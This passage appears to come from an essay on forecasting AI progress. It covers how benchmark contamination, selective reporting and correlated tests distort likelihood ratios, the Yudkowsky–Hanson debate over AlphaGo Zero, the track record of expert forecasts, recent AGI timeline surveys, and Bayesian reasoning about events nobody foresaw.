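Such a leak is called contamination: test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data, and the model can then answer from memory. In targeted training, the developer instead makes new practice material that resembles the test. The model may gain a real skill, but perhaps a much narrower one than the test was meant to measure. Contamination and targeted training both raise the pass rate of systems without open-ended competence, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

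A benchmark's name can obscure the possibility that a system passed without the skill being tested. Mitchell (2021) points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, such as reading comprehension. When programs outscored people on these benchmarks, headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading. But many of the benchmarks contained statistical patterns that let a program find the right answer without understanding the passage. Anyone estimating a likelihood ratio therefore has to consider how a system could pass without the skill.

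The choice of which results to publish also matters. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each as informative as the unseen games, and announces only one, which its system passed. A competent system would almost certainly pass at least one of the five, but an incompetent system would also do so 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The announcement should therefore move the forecaster from 20 percent to only 27 percent. If she doesn't know about the other four tests, she will move to 50 percent.

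Researchers often prefer tests that look nearly solvable, because they can't tell which ideas help if every system scores zero. AI systems will therefore master many of these tests within a few years even if their general competence improves slowly. ARC Prize instead designs each new test around the remaining gap between AI and people, so low scores on a new ARC Prize test are weak evidence that progress has stalled.

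Counting related tests as separate evidence can make a forecaster far too confident. If each pass had a likelihood ratio of 4 and the tests were independent, two passes would move her from 20 to 80 percent, and ten would move her above 99.999 percent. But the same shortcut or practice material may help a system pass all of them. Suppose that among systems that passed one test of unseen games, 95 percent of the competent ones and 80 percent of the others would pass a second. The first pass moves her from 20 to 50 percent, but the second has a ratio of only 1.19 and moves her to 54 percent.

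VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce in ten days of November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, many solved conjectures in combinatorics, and two proposals in theoretical physics, one for a quantum theory of gravity. These results all come from mathematics and theoretical physics and probably relied on a small number of models, so they are much weaker evidence of general competence than the same number of successes in unrelated kinds of work would be.

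### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early successes give no reason to expect human-level AI. Borrowing a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, he called it a "first-step fallacy" to believe that every improvement in a program is progress toward that goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

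Mitchell agrees, and thinks it is a fallacy to treat narrow and general intelligence as points on one continuum. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps toward general intelligence. She thinks common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle on this supposed path.

The monkey would climb the tree just as easily whether or not trees led to the moon, so the climb has a likelihood ratio of 1. But a method of building AI can fail when researchers try it on a new kind of problem, and a general method should fail less often than a narrow one. If a general method succeeds on 90 percent of new kinds of problem and a narrow method on 50 percent, five successes in a row have a likelihood ratio of 1.8⁵, or about 19. They would raise the probability that the method is general from 20 percent to 83 percent. Repeated successes by one method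 are therefore better evidence than a single first step. The earlier waves of optimism that Mitchell describes mostly rested on different methods, including hand-written rules in the 1980s, whereas the major successes since about 2010 have come from deep neural networks.

The calculation is valid only if the problems are really different and people report failures as well as successes. It also depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative is that deep learning works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, it predicts success at Go, programming and formal mathematics as strongly as the hypothesis that deep learning works on everything. More successes of that kind can't separate the two hypotheses, but successes at work that is hard to check could.

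Mitchell stressed that things people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines. Commenting on a forum post with the same title as Mitchell's paper (Eevee🔹, 2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, math and physics might too. He also thought GPT-3 was a real step toward general intelligence, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples. Bill Benzon objected that chess and Go are finite games, while math and physics are open-ended. Mathematics has since turned out as Ngo suggested. It is open-ended in Benzon's sense, but its results can be checked automatically, as in a game.

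In the same discussion, Luke Muehlhauser complained that skeptics such as Mitchell seldom gave numbers, so he couldn't tell whether they expected slower progress than forecasters who did. The lack of numbers also makes it hard to judge later how much a surprising result should count against the skeptics.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether a single AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world, an event Yudkowsky called "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve through accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts, built by many companies. Yudkowsky put more weight on the system's basic design.

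AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go in 2017 without any human games and became superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, considered this evidence for his side of that debate. The program used none of the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better as a result. It was also simpler than earlier versions, with a single neural network, and it came from one laboratory rather than a market in specialized components. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human player.

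Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but said that people had needed centuries to get as far in the same system. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress had to assume that the world contains many vital facts that AI can't learn quickly, and should watch for evidence against that assumption.

Hanson answered that computer science already had simple tools that do superhuman work on scattered tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed that a system as broad as the world economy would need complex combinations of such tools, not that no more of them would be found. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

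An earlier reply to Yudkowsky about the original AlphaGo, in *[Link] AlphaGo*, objected that his argument "proves too much". By the same reasoning, when programs mastered checkers and chess, someone could have said that searching through many possible moves was the foundation of intelligence and only engineering remained. That would have been wrong, since such search did not even lead to strong play at Go.

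Both objections imply a likelihood ratio not far above 1. If useful tools of this kind appear every few years anyway, AlphaGo Zero is only slightly more probable on Yudkowsky's view than on Hanson's. More results like it would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's post that one could say much the same about GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power to beat many specialized programs.

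Later developments have supported Yudkowsky's view of how general a simple design can be, and they make Hanson's "centuries" look far too long. They fit Hanson's views better on some other points. Developers pay for training material from particular industries, models depend heavily on the software around them, and no laboratory has a large lead, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

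### How forecasts have fared

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Others were surprised too, though less by its most famous match, against Lee Sedol. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the probability that a Go program would beat a professional rose from 30 to 90 percent after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional. Just before AlphaGo played Lee, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open gave it about a 65 percent chance of winning. Yudkowsky later remembered superforecasters giving it only 20 percent. Memories like this can make a result seem more surprising than it was, so a forecaster who wants to learn from a surprise should look up the old forecasts.

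Forecasters also expected later milestones to take longer than they did. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The result favors the experts because they gave this outcome nearly 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did, though a single question isn't enough to rank the two groups. A forecast of 50 percent would have given it about 22 times the superforecasters' probability.

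The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came only a year later. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60 percent chance by 2040 would mean about 6 percent in the first year. The panel was right to think the event likely, but seems to have expected it much later.

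Forecasts of how long AI would take to do everything have often been too short. Mitchell recalls that in 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

In these examples, people's forecasts were too cautious for tasks with a clear score and too confident for work in the open world. We would expect this if they underestimated how much an automatic check helps. But the examples come from different decades and very different people, and well-known errors are a biased sample of all forecasts. The pattern is a reason to be careful about changing forecasts about managing companies because of a surprising result in mathematics, but we can't use it to work out how much to discount that result.

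### Current forecasts

The panel's most recent forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as a person.

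The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. These dates all assume agreement before 2100, so the overall forecast is later. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s.

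People who run AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner. In May, Hassabis told Axios that it could arrive in four years or less (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). By October he expected it in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He does not seem to base this on benchmark records, because according to 程, he regards chasing higher scores on fixed tests as optimization on narrow tasks. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In November 2026, Digg reported that he gives a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028.

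Part of the gap comes from definitions. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and Legg's "minimal" suggests a less demanding standard. Neither definition requires the system to beat the top tenth of professionals in every office occupation at a limited price. Laboratory leaders may also know about unreleased models, but they have a commercial interest in optimism.

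The survey is also several months old, which is a long time in AI. When the same panelists predicted the longest 80 percent time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-6 Astra's results on unseen games and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later. The panel would probably give earlier dates today, though its members have been slow to change their minds before. Over the previous nine months, 74 percent of those who answered both times had moved their estimate of AI's impact in 2040 by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

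Finding the best expert would not remove most of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasting AI as a large-world problem

The forecaster in the worked example had to estimate how often systems without open-ended competence would pass each test. That group is a catch-all that includes systems that memorized similar games, systems that can learn only games, and kinds of system nobody has thought of. The future of AI is itself a large world, because forecasters can't list every kind of system in advance. Ten years ago, few people would have listed an AI model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't produce acceptable work for a small research organization.

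Binmore argues that nobody has justified Bayes' rule as the rational way to learn in a large world, where a person may meet an event she never considered and have good reason to start her reasoning over. On this view, the forecast's move from 20 to 50 percent is correct only within a small model of the future.

One reply is to reserve some probability for the unforeseen. Suppose a forecaster gives 18 percent to the kinds of competence she can imagine, 72 percent to the kinds of incompetence she can imagine, and 10 percent to everything else. Her probability of competence is then between 18 and 28 percent, depending on what the reserve contains. After the system passes a test on unseen games, her probability is between 37 and 63 percent, because she can't say how likely an unforeseen kind of system was to pass. The reserve keeps her from false precision, but the test result widens her range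 from 10 percentage points to 26.

When an unforeseen possibility appears, she needs a rule for fitting it in. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism, which shrinks the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, derives a similar rule within an extension of Savage's theory in which a person's list of states and outcomes can change. In his example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear plant on an island has not thought of tsunamis. If the planner had considered only earthquakes (60 percent) and fires (40 percent) as the most likely cause of a disaster, and now gives tsunamis 25 percent, the others fall to 45 and 30 percent.

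The rule does not determine how much probability to give the tsunami. Keeping the old proportions may also be wrong if the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. For instance, the success of language models added a new route to general AI, but also made hand-written rules look less promising relative to other methods that learn from data. A forecaster would have to assign some probability to the new route and then update the others in the ordinary way.

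Dietrich's theory also allows a person's probability for an event to depend on how she describes it. In his example, someone thinks a war between two countries is likely until she considers that one would have to attack the other, and finds either attack implausible. Forecasts of AGI may change in the same way when people spell out how it would come about.

Another reply is to use ranges of probabilities. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, Svetlova and van Elst (2014) give the example of an untested coin, whose chance of heads a person might put between 45 and 55 percent. If the forecaster starts between 10 and 30 percent, and thinks the likelihood ratio for the unseen games is between 1.6 and 4, she ends between 15 and 63 percent. For the game the system trained on, with a ratio of 1.125, she ends between 11 and 33 percent. These ranges are wide, but any starting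 probability rises in both cases, and it rises more with the unseen games.

Svetlova and van Elst point out that most theories of this kind represent doubt about the probabilities but still assume a complete list of states. Binmore's version allows for new events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2035, and then thinks for the first time of a case where AI can do them but governments forbid it. The new event can't be more likely than 30 percent, and nothing on her old list guarantees it, so she gives it a range from 0 to 30 percent. To make a decision, she would use an average of the two ends. An equally weighted arithmetic average gives 15 percent, but a geometric average, which Binmore finds more attractive, gives zero, so she would ignore the new possibility.

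Binmore has no objection to Bayesian methods when similar starting probabilities have worked well in similar cases. Many short-term questions about AI meet this condition, such as whether a model will reach a certain benchmark score by next summer, because forecasters can check their record on dozens of earlier questions. Nobody has such a record for predicting when AI will be able to manage companies. A likelihood ratio can still show whether a test result should raise or lower the probability, but the resulting percentage is only a rough guess.
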